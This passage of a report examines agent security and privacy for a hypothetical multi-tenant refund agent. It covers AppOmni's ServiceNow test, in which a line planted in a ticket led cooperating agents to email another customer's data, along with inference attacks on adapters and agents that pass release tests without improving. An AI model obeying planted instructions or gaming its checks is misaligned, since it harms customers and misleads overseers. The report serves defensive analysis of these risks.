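In late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested agents on ServiceNow. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a system of cooperating specialised agents, in which one may read a support ticket, another look up customer records and a third update the system. Costello added a line to a ticket telling any AI agent that read it to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent assigned to categorise the ticket did not have to do this itself, because it called on other agents that could read the records and send email.

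Reviewers could miss this if they assess each agent separately. The agent that reads tickets may have no access to email, and the one that sends email may never read anything an outsider wrote, but once they can call each other, a ticket can influence both. Adding an email agent later could also make an old, unchanged ticket-sorting agent dangerous.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, crediting him, but left the feature on by default. The company was partly right, since the agents acted with the permissions of the person who had started them and no permission check had failed. But that person was often an administrator, while the instruction came from whoever had written the ticket, which makes this another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

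Costello thinks only human approval would fix the problem, though he accepts that this would defeat much of the purpose of automation. He would at least have customers choose whether to switch the feature on. Another option, which follows from Baig and colleagues' argument, is to give agents working on an outsider's ticket access to that ticket and little else. Routine sorting could then continue without approval, but tasks that need other records would still require a person or a separate permission.

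ServiceNow reacted differently to BodySnatcher, another flaw AppOmni discovered, and fixed it quickly. An attacker who knew only an account holder's email address could impersonate that person because a feature linked accounts automatically. The difference in reaction is understandable because impersonation breaks a rule the provider has already set, so everyone agrees that it is a fault. But when an agent misuses permissions it has been granted, the provider can leave the customer to decide how much access is too much.

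### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The number of published flaws in a product depends on how hard researchers have looked as well as on how many flaws it has. If researchers find two of one product's ten flaws and both of another's two, each product has two published flaws, but the first has eight more. A product that no researcher has examined would have no published flaws, which a buyer could mistake for safety. Rovo, with two published leaks, therefore isn't necessarily less safe than a rival with none.

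A demonstration also does not show how often an attack succeeds, because the attack has to work only once and researchers can adjust their prompt until it does. Laboratory tests such as the MemClaw study at least counted failed attempts.

Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. After the March leak from ChatGPT, Check Point's head of research told The Hacker News (2026) that organisations need layered protection between themselves and AI vendors. This is sensible advice, but it also describes what security companies sell. Commercial interest is a reason to be careful with claims that every similar product has the same problem, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a finding when the provider then issues a fix, as OpenAI, Atlassian and Salesforce did.

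The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that nobody suffered harm. RovoBlast left a log that looked like research, and the attack in PromptArmor's demonstration left nothing visible in the chat, so a customer who lost data this way might never find out. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws, but it covers only flaws with a CVE number. Neither Rovo leak had one, so their absence from the catalogue on 8 August doesn't show that nobody exploited them. A provider can also find and repair a fault on its own servers without telling anyone.

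The failures above put emails, conversations, files and business records at risk, but none involved something an agent had learned. Such data is relatively easy to trace, since a tester can put an invented API key in one account and look for it in another. A learned lesson would be harder to recognise. If customer A's agent began to avoid a courier because of customer B's lost parcels, the rule might contain no name or order number, and A's staff could reasonably assume the agent had learned it from A's own cases.

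## What can pass between customers when an agent learns from all of them

If the refund agent learns from retailers A and B together, its lessons can pass A's information to B without giving B access to A's records. A lesson is new text, or a small change in the model's weights, that the system derives from the records, and it stays in use after the firm restricts access to them. Firms still have good reasons to pool what their agents learn.

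### What pooling adds

Suppose one refund claim in 50,000 involves a new kind of fraud, and each retailer settles 200 claims a day. Retailer A would meet the fraud about once every 250 days, while 500 such retailers together would meet it about twice a day. If they shared an agent that learned from all of them, a new customer could also start with a competent agent, and the firm would maintain one agent instead of 500.

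*Learning from Others, Acting for You* measured how the benefit of shared experience depends on what a user's agent already has in memory. The study divided recorded web tasks among 20 simulated users in different ways. Shared experience raised the percentage of correct steps by 4.1 points when the agent's own memory held nothing about the website. The gain fell to 1.3 points when that memory covered about half of the tasks, and disappeared at 99% coverage. An established retailer may therefore gain little from pooling except in rare cases.

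### Why locking the records is not enough

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that trains a model on internal documents, including pay policies that one employee, Bob, isn't allowed to read. If Bob can use the model, it may paraphrase the policies in its answers to him. A filter on the model's output can't determine whether an answer came from documents that are closed to Bob.

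The Microsoft researchers propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document used to train it. An early version of this rule is part of Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product. The rule was written for employees of one company, and it is much more restrictive between companies. Clerks at A may not read B's private records, and B's clerks may not read A's, so nobody at either retailer could use a model trained on both. The firm could train a shared model only on material open to both, such as published policies or lessons that A had agreed to release.

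### Four designs

The strictest design gives each tenant its own memory, tools and weights. A second uses one base model for all tenants and trains an adapter for each. In a third, the agents write lessons as text, remove identifying details and put the lessons in a common pool. The fourth is federated training, in which each tenant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the weight changes to a central server.

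| Design | What leaves retailer A | What could reach retailer B | What the firm must do if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | Nothing | Nothing that A's agent learned | Delete A's stores |
| Shared base, tenant adapters | Nothing, if the firm never trains the base on tenants' data | Nothing from A's adapter, if the service loads the right one | Delete A's adapter |
| Pooled lessons | Text without names | Business rules in the text | Find and rewrite every lesson that drew on A |
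| Federated training | Changes in weights | Whatever the combined model remembers | Retrain the model or make it unlearn |

Adapters need few enough resources to be practical for a large service, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes deployments with thousands of them on one base model. But some efficient designs give the adapters a common part that every customer's data updates, which *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns can complicate isolation. According to *Symbiosis* (2025), the company that runs the base model may also be able to reconstruct a customer's adapter from the intermediate results it processes. The Symbiosis system counters this by adding noise on the customer's side and subtracting the noise's effect afterwards.

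The base model needs the same care. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that fine-tuning a model on new data can bring out text it memorised in earlier training. It shows pieces of *New York Times* articles that researchers extracted from ChatGPT this way. If the firm had trained the shared base model on A's conversations, B might bring out some of them by training its own adapter.

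### What a model keeps from its training data

A model has memorised a piece of text if it can reproduce it. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies the usual test, which is to prompt the model with the k tokens that precede the text in a training record and always select the most likely next token. If the model produces the exact continuation, the text is "k-extractable".

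The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s·UV

Here s is a fixed scale, U has r columns, and V has r rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Its small size doesn't guarantee that it holds little of A's data.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can store in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on random text, which a model can predict only by storing it. The adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per adapter parameter on a very small model, and at least 2 on Qwen2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with r = 16 on a model of 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes, or roughly 10,000 refund records of 1,000 characters each.

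How much of that capacity goes to private facts depends on the training method. The researchers planted random eight-digit identifiers in a set of training records and trained on the set three times. When the adapter learned from written answers, it stored 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits if the identifier appeared once in the set, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. With 2.6 bits missing, someone guessing from the model's probabilities would be right about one time in six. With GRPO, a method that only rewards the model's own correct answers, the adapter stored none, because the model never produced a planted identifier. Training the refund agent on clerks' written corrections may therefore store more of A's private facts than training it on ratings, though the experiment used a small model and invented records.

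A model can store a fact without revealing it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA were highly resistant to attempts to extract training text, even under a looser definition of memorisation.

#### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is an easier attack, because the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether the model trained on it. B might use it to check whether a certain complaint came from one of A's shoppers. A simple score compares the model before and after fine-tuning:

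score(x) = L(x; base) − L(x; fine-tuned)

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text x. If fine-tuning lowered the loss by an unusually large amount, x was probably in the training set.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen such attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so guessing gives 0.5. After three passes over the training data, the best attacks on Llama-2, an older open model, reached between 0.72 and 0.78 depending on the data. After ten passes, they approached 1. Most of the improvement over earlier attacks came from using the public base model for comparison, which anyone who downloads an adapter can do.

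The attackers had the full weights, whereas B would normally see only the agent's answers. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied student-and-teacher training like Keeta's, in which only the teacher sees a reference answer, and found that the trained student's text alone can still show which examples it learned from.

#### Facts about a whole business

A's most sensitive information may be a property of its whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain disease, rather than any single record. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that estimate such properties. In the simplest attack, an outsider with no access to the weights gives a medical model trained on the data a prompt such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many of the conversations it generates and counts how many involve the disease.

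The estimate from a shared model covers all the tenants combined, but a tenant can subtract its own part. Suppose the firm trained the refund model on equal numbers of conversations from A and B, and 6% of the conversations the model generates involve suspected fraud. If B knows that its own rate is 2%, it can calculate that A's is about 10%. With 500 retailers, B would learn only the average rate of the other 499.

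*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the finished model to generate a chosen, false proportion. This method works without the original data, but the firm has to know which proportions its customers want to hide.

### Lessons without names

Suppose A's agent stores this lesson: "Retailer A pays claims under $40 without review and sends a shopper's third claim in 30 days to the fraud team." Software that removes names would delete "Retailer A" but leave the rule, which is more valuable than the name. A dishonest shopper who learns the rule can claim $39 twice a month without review. If the pool has only two members, B also knows whose rule it is.

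Removing details works imperfectly even for personal data, where the software has a list of things to look for. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool left 74% of the information in a set of medical questions unprotected. No comparable list exists for trade secrets, because the same figure, such as $40, may be a public price in one sentence and a secret fraud threshold in the next.

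A better method replaces the value with an instruction to look it up, such as "check the retailer's limit for payment without review". *Learning from Others, Acting for You* tells the model to do this when writing shared lessons, but its experiments measured task success, not leakage. *XferAgent* (2026) removes task-specific details before agents share experience, but states that this gives no formal privacy guarantee. Other systems sort memories instead of rewriting them. *AIM* (Hasan and Vesal, 2026) classifies each memory as private to one user or open to all. A's fraud threshold fits neither class, because all of A's fraud staff need it and nobody at B should have it.

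A provider can test for such leaks by planting facts. Wang and colleagues put invented personal details into neutrally named files, such as a half-finished loan application, and checked whether the details reached the user's own memory or another user's. The refund firm could give A's test account a limit of $41.37 and search the common pool for that number.

Hiding a lesson's text doesn't prevent people from inferring it from the agent's behavior either. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) compared what agents did with and without a secret set of instructions, and inferred enough of the instructions to raise other agents' success rate by an average of 6.88 percentage points. A payment limit is easier to infer. If it is a whole number of dollars up to 200, someone can find it with at most eight test claims by halving the range each time. A dishonest shopper could also test A's own agent this way,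 but if the pooled agent applied A's limit at B, B's staff would see the limit in their daily work.

### Sending updates instead of records

In federated training, tenant i trains the current model on its nᵢ records and returns a change in the weights, Δᵢ. The server combines the changes, usually in proportion to the number of records, where N is the total:

θ_new = θ_old + Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) Δᵢ

Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, extend the idea from weights to memories, tools and skills, while raw records and full transcripts stay at each organisation. They describe a trade-off between usefulness, privacy leakage and communication overhead, so they don't claim that keeping records local removes the leakage.

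An update can reveal the text used to compute it because that text determined how the model's weights changed. *SOMP* (2026) considers a server that follows the rules but examines what it receives. Earlier attacks had reconstructed whole batches of text exactly from combined updates, and SOMP's attack works better on long texts and large batches. Encryption can hide the updates from the server, and *SHE-LoRA* (2025) reduces the overhead by encrypting only selected parts.

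Even if nothing about the tenants' records could be learned at the server, the model it sends back would still be trained on all of them, with the same risks of memorisation. Federated training also doesn't help the refund firm much, because the firm already holds both retailers' records. It is more useful to companies that run agents on their own machines and don't trust anyone to collect the data.

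### Differential privacy and the size of a customer

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(Train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Train(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the model would probably have come out much the same without the record. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and "pure" differential privacy sets it to zero. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, someone who first thinks a record is 50% likely to be in the data can become at most 52.5% sure by studying the model.

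The standard training method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes how the model learns from each batch of B records. For every record, the software calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which that record would move the weights. It shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together and adds random noise:

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise], with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

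Clipping limits how much one record can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. More noise (a larger σ) gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model. In *Leaky Students*, this kind of training made membership inference little better than guessing, but the models improved less at their tasks. Ran and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, combined protection with good performance in their tests, while differential privacy did not.

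The guarantee covers one record, and a customer has many. To compare a model trained with A's 1,000 records with one trained without them, we have to apply the inequality 1,000 times, and each step multiplies the bound by e^ε. For k records, pure differential privacy therefore guarantees only

ε_tenant = k · ε_record = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

The factor e^100 is about 10⁴³, so the formula allows an observer to become practically certain that A's data was there. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one. This matters most for facts that many records share. A's $40 limit affects thousands of claims, so removing any one claim barely changes what a model learns, and the model can learn the limit without violating the per-record guarantee.

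Reaching ε = 1 for A in this way would require ε = 0.001 per record, and therefore far more noise. Bhatt and colleagues consider it impractical to protect such large groups. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluates another method, which protects individual users by clipping each user's whole contribution instead of each record. If the refund firm did the same for tenants, the noise on each weight in an average over n tenants would have a standard deviation of σC/n. With σ = 1, that is C/500 for 500 retailers and C/2 for only A and B. With only those two, the noise on each weight would be half as large as the biggest change they could make together to the entire model.

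Protecting a whole tenant also removes part of the reason for pooling. If only A has seen a new kind of fraud, the guarantee requires the model to be nearly the same as it would have been without A, so B can't learn about the fraud from it. The model can learn about the fraud once 50 retailers have seen it, but by then more of them have lost money.

The privacy guarantee weakens further each time the agent learns from the same record. If a record is used in 52 weekly updates at ε = 0.1 each, the values add up to 5.2, enough to raise a 50% suspicion that the record was used to 99.5%. Better accounting can give a lower total, but *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes tracking that total across an agent's many queries in one session as an open problem.

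### When a customer leaves

If customer A ends its contract, the firm can delete A's separate memory and adapter, along with the logs and copies. Pooled lessons are harder to remove because good pools merge entries, so one lesson may combine A's experience with that of many other customers. In three tests in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, merging left 40, 17 and 1 shared lessons, while only adding new ones left between 462 and 493 and gave worse results. To remove A's contribution, the firm would need a list of contributors for each lesson, or would have to rebuild the pool from the remaining customers' records.

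The dependable way to remove A's influence from weights trained on pooled data is to retrain without A's records, starting from a version that never saw them. If 10% of 500 retailers leave each year, the firm would have to retrain about once a week unless it handled several departures together.

Unlearning takes less computation than retraining because it only trains the existing model a little further, so that it loses specified material and keeps the rest. The material can seem to be gone but return when the provider quantizes the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a set of news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision but about 54% after rounding to 4 bits. This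 can happen because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and found the same problem at 4 bits but not at 8. None of the seven combined thorough forgetting, good performance and resistance to rounding. Two other papers report better results for their own methods. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either precision. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), word-for-word memorisation of news articles stayed low at 4 bits (a score of 5.79), but a score for knowledge of their content rose 9.43 points to 28.80.

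Further training can also reverse unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's score on the material to be forgotten fell from 78.9 to zero, then returned to 78.2 after researchers deliberately retrained it. An agent that learns from use also keeps training. A firm that relies on unlearning should therefore test for A's data in the rounded model its customers use, and repeat the test after later updates.

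### Pooling or separation

Strict separation protects A's secrets without relying on software to recognise them, and makes it simple for A to leave. It also stops mistakes and attacks from spreading between customers. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one compromised agent can spread harm to a whole population through shared knowledge. Bad lessons spread the same way, even without an attack. When *Learning from Others, Acting for You* replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts, the agents with shared memory lost 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for those with only local memory.

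However, many of the measured leaks happened only when the attacker had the model's weights or the secret appeared many times in training, and none of these studies measured theft from a working refund service. The losses from separation are more predictable. B will pay for frauds that A's agent can already recognise, and a new retailer will repeat the early mistakes of the others.

The firm can make different choices for different kinds of lessons. A loses almost nothing by sharing a lesson about a courier's public tracking page. Prices, supplier terms and fraud limits can stay with A, even though other retailers would find them useful. A fraud pattern that A has discovered falls between these cases, since A might gladly warn others about the fraud but keep its detection method private. Someone at A could read such a lesson and approve its release, which would satisfy the rule that Bhatt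 and colleagues propose. This works for lessons stored as text, but A's staff can't review a change in the model's weights in the same way.

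## Rules and tests for an agent that keeps changing

A company can let the refund agent learn and still control it by treating each change as a software release, with a version number, a test and a way to undo it. *AgentDevel* (2026) organises self-evolution this way, keeping one official version of the agent and preparing a single candidate to replace it. The system discards the candidate if it fails the release gate, which is the test or approval a change must pass before it takes effect. The main drawback is the amount of testing, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

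### One change, step by step

Suppose the agent that serves retailer A finds that staff almost never reject a claim under $30 after seeing the photograph, and proposes to stop asking for photographs with those claims. The firm first needs a record of the current agent, including its prompt, memory, tools, workflow and weights (or the exact version of a rented model). Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, gives each version a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its text. His system logs every proposal and test result before a change can take effect. The log entries are chained together, so a routine check detects whether anyone has removed or reordered entries.

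The log records what the firm changed, but an old version may not behave as it used to. The company hosting the model may update it, or a tool may start returning different data. To catch such changes, the firm would also have to record model settings and tool responses, and regularly send the agent a fixed set of prompts.

The proposal should specify who will receive the change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) separates three questions: who receives a change, whether the evidence for it extends beyond the cases that prompted it, and who may authorise it. Here the evidence comes from cheap clothes, so the firm should offer the change only to A.

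The firm then tests the candidate on held-out cases, which are past claims with known answers that the agent hasn't learned from. AgentDevel compares the old and new versions case by case and counts both the passes that become failures and the failures that become passes. If a candidate fixes 40 of 1,000 claims and breaks 30 others, its accuracy rises by one percentage point, but 30 shoppers get a wrong answer where the old version was right.

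A separate set of safety cases should include fraudulent claims, injected instructions and requests for retailer B's data. Chen and colleagues recommend holding back or narrowing a candidate that performs just as well but has wider tool authority, skips a required confirmation or refuses less often. Dropping the photograph arguably skips a confirmation, so someone at A should decide whether to allow it, even if accuracy improves.

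An agent that writes its own changes may also find ways to pass the test without improving. Several designs try to prevent this:

- In *ExecCritic* (2026), the person responsible for the release fixes the test cases, the minimum improvement and the cost budget before running either version. Nobody may remove or relabel a case afterwards.
- *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate agent to reject updates that copy failed questions and their answers into the agent's files.
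- *RegenHarness* (2026), a system for robots, gives the updating software no permission to weaken its own acceptance test or the safety interlocks.

If the candidate passes, the firm can run it beside the old version. Both receive real claims, but only the old version's decisions take effect, and staff examine the cases where the two disagree. This test does not show how shoppers will react to the new version. Some might start making false claims for $29 once they learn that nobody asks for a photograph.

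The firm therefore releases the change to a small share of shoppers and monitors complaints, payments and a random sample of decisions. If A settles 200 claims a day and the new version gets 5% of them, the new version handles ten a day and takes a month to reach 300. If something goes wrong, the firm rolls back to the last accepted version.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the agent's files, but it doesn't recover refunds already paid or withdraw emails already sent. A limited release keeps these losses small. If the photograph rule proved wrong after ten days, A would have lost at most $3,000 on the 100 claims in the trial, instead of up to $60,000 on all 2,000 claims.

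The agent's memory also kept changing during those ten days. Restoring the old memory removes lessons based on the bad rule, but it also removes shoppers' new addresses and any useful corrections from staff. To keep these, the firm needs to know which version of the agent wrote each entry.

Lessons may also have spread to other agents or into training data. Chen and colleagues discuss a proposed defence against EVOMAL, the attack that spreads through copied skills. The defence quarantines a bad skill so that agents can't retrieve it again, but it doesn't repair the copies that agents have already made. If the photograph rule had reached B's agent, rolling back A's agent would leave B's unchanged.

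### A test of a release gate

Akhtyamov tested a release gate in a simulated lender's compliance check. A program either flagged for review or cleared people and companies that had matched a watchlist or a news report. Partway through, the simulation changed the flagging rule, for example by raising the ownership threshold from 25% to 40%. The old program then flagged too many cases, and a search program proposed repairs.

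The gate tested each repair on past cases. Suppose it corrects b errors of the kind it targets and introduces c new ones, among n cases where such an error is possible. The gate accepted the repair only if it met two conditions:

(b − c)/n − 1.96 × standard error > 0

(previously correct cases that become wrong) / (all previously correct cases) ≤ 0.5%

The first condition requires an improvement large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the second limits the damage elsewhere. One comparison version had no such gate and accepted any repair that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. Another kept the gate but evaluated old cases by the old rule.

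| System | Changes proposed | Accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Runs that ended with over 10% of true flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, with past cases relabelled under the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| No gate, only a check on visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |
| Gate, with the old labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

The ungated system went wrong because it got feedback on only some of its errors. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they found the false alarms but few of the missed cases. The system reduced the errors they could see by flagging fewer cases. In one set of ten runs, it ended up missing 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. A refund agent gets similarly lopsided feedback, since shoppers complain when it wrongly refuses a claim but not when it wrongly pays one.

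With the old labels, the gate rejected every proposal, including the exactly correct repair, which it rejected 470 times. So if A cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, someone must recalculate the right answers for past claims before using those claims as tests. Akhtyamov points out that the system would faithfully learn any mistake in the new rule.

The gate also rejected some good changes. In the hardest condition, it rejected the correct repair 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. When the limit on newly broken cases was raised from 0.5% to 1%, all ten runs recovered and no harmful change got through.

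Neither the agent nor the program proposing changes was a language model, so the test doesn't show how the gate would handle free-text edits. The zero in the table is also weak evidence, because the cases used to look for harmful changes came from the same data as the gate's own test cases. A change that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. The damage done by the ungated system is more informative.

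One version of the experiment also tested a simple drift monitor, which looks for a lasting change in results. It triggered a search for repairs when the share of false alarms among reviewed cases stayed five percentage points above normal for two periods of 500 cases each. This version found the repair in all ten medium-difficulty runs where the new rule needed a different kind of check. A retailer with 200 claims a day would need five days to collect those 1,000 cases. The monitor tracked only false alarms, so it could have missed an agent that flagged too few cases.

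### The arithmetic of testing every version

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The Wilson interval used for MemClaw gives 1.3% because it allows for error in both directions. The result applies only to the version tested and to claims like those in the test.

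Suppose the firm has a separate variant of the agent for each of 1,000 retailers, and each variant changes every day. Over 30 days it would need

1,000 variants × 30 versions × 300 trials = 9,000,000 trials

The computing is manageable. If each trial takes ten seconds, running about 35 at a time would finish them all within the month. Finding the cases is harder, because a retailer that settles 200 claims a day would need 300 test claims with known answers for each day's version. The firm could reuse old claims, but the agent may gradually adapt to them, and the trials would then no longer be independent evidence.

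Repeated testing also produces false passes. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the agent submitted 14 such versions, at least one would probably pass. *ExecCritic*'s rule of fixing the criteria in advance doesn't solve this, so the firm should also limit how many candidates it tests against the same gate. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a high-probability guarantee for changes that pass its two-gate rule. But the validation cases are a sample of users' tasks, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a new kind of fraud missing from that sample.

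Releasing changes in batches reduces the number of versions to test. With one release every ten days, the firm needs 900,000 trials a month instead of 9 million. But useful corrections take longer to release, and if a batch of ten changes fails, staff have to find out which change caused the failure.

Limiting what may change can reduce testing further. *ETA* (2026), another robotics system, lets a model propose new guidance but not rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. Akhtyamov keeps the weights fixed and allows changes only to instructions, the logic of tool calls and the way the agent combines approved components. A firm could go further and let the refund agent change only the claim value below which it skips the photograph, within a range of $0 to $30. The firm could then test the most permissive setting, $30, thoroughly and approve the whole range in advance. The agent would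 learn less, since it couldn't discover that a courier's delivery record is better evidence than a photograph.

Fixed permissions outside the agent need no new trials when the agent changes. If a payment gateway limits refunds to $2,000 a day for each retailer, no version of the agent can exceed that limit. The agent could still refuse valid claims, so the firm has to test for wrongful refusals. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* suggests making the gate stricter when the damage from a bad update could spread further. A note about one shopper might need only an automatic check, while a rule for all 1,000 retailers would justify thousands of trials.

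### Guardrails that evolve

A guardrail is a check that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, and it can become outdated. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, a study from November 2026, tests a system called EVOLVE that writes new guardrails as it meets new risks. For each proposed action, a language model identifies the risk and decides whether it needs a program to check the action. If so, the model writes a small one in Python and, where possible, merges it with a similar program from EVOLVE's library. The system runs the program in a sandbox, and an auditing agent looks for ten types of security flaw. It repairs a faulty program up to three times and discards it if it still fails, so only programs that pass enter the library.

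The researchers tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks with 571, 817 and 352 cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 and beat four other defences in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. The researchers reported an F1 improvement over the best alternative of 41.1% on one benchmark but only 7.4% and 9.0% on the others.

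More than 20% of the new guardrails written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained security flaws before the audit. The audit reduced the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tasks. A language model judged these results by looking for the same kinds of flaw that the auditing agent had tried to repair, so the figures could leave out flaws that both models overlooked.

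The researchers also froze one library and tested it without further learning. On 252 cases, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62.7% without tools to 78.2% with them, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. EVOLVE had built the library from these same cases, so the result doesn't show how well frozen tools handle new risks.

Accumulated experience may account for only a small part of EVOLVE's performance. When the researchers stopped it from reusing and merging old tools, its F1 on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.89. Restricting it to a fixed list of risks lowered the score to 0.64. Most of the benefit seems to come from analysing each case from scratch, which a frozen release could also do if its instructions allowed it.

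### What the rules say about change

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on systems that keep learning, but they cover only high-risk uses, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the firm would need to reconsider if the agent began deciding which shoppers could pay by instalments.

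Before selling a high-risk system, a provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was unforeseen in the assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change legally creates a new system, which needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented. Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs, as could happen if the refund agent learned from its own past decisions.

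For a self-evolving agent, it is unclear how precisely the provider must describe a change in advance. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes an "update envelope" that sets out the allowed changes and their expected effects on performance. The $0-to-$30 photograph limit would fit easily, but a promise that the agent will "learn from feedback" would not, because it doesn't specify which changes are allowed. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the European Commission hasn't said whether drift within set limits counts as foreseen if nobody could predict its course. A draft European standard would let providers treat learning as planned maintenance if they document the changes and expected performance beforehand.

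The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's process doesn't apply to refunds, but the same three parts would be useful in an agreement between the firm and its retailers.

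US bank regulators have taken a looser approach. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and says banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it.

In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for its examiners that covers agents. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI.) The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

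Under the OCC's framework, testing a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or a vendor's changes can alter its behaviour, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says banks may match how often they test to how fast the system changes, and reassess its permitted use after a material change.

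| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plans | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | AI in medical devices | Mainly generative and agentic AI in the banks it supervises |
| Changes planned in advance | No new assessment if the provider documented them | No new submission if they follow the authorised plan | No approval in advance |
| Unplanned changes | A new assessment if they affect compliance or the intended purpose | May need a new submission | The bank may reassess the use |
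| Legal force | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Binding on a manufacturer that uses a plan | Creates no new requirements for banks |

Akhtyamov gives the December 2027 date, which follows a delay the EU agreed this year. Some other high-risk duties start in 2028, as Hindustan Times notes. The OCC's framework may affect banks before then, because examiners can use it to decide what to ask. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators were already asking banks in October whether they could trace agents' decisions and shut agents down.

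### Who answers for a change

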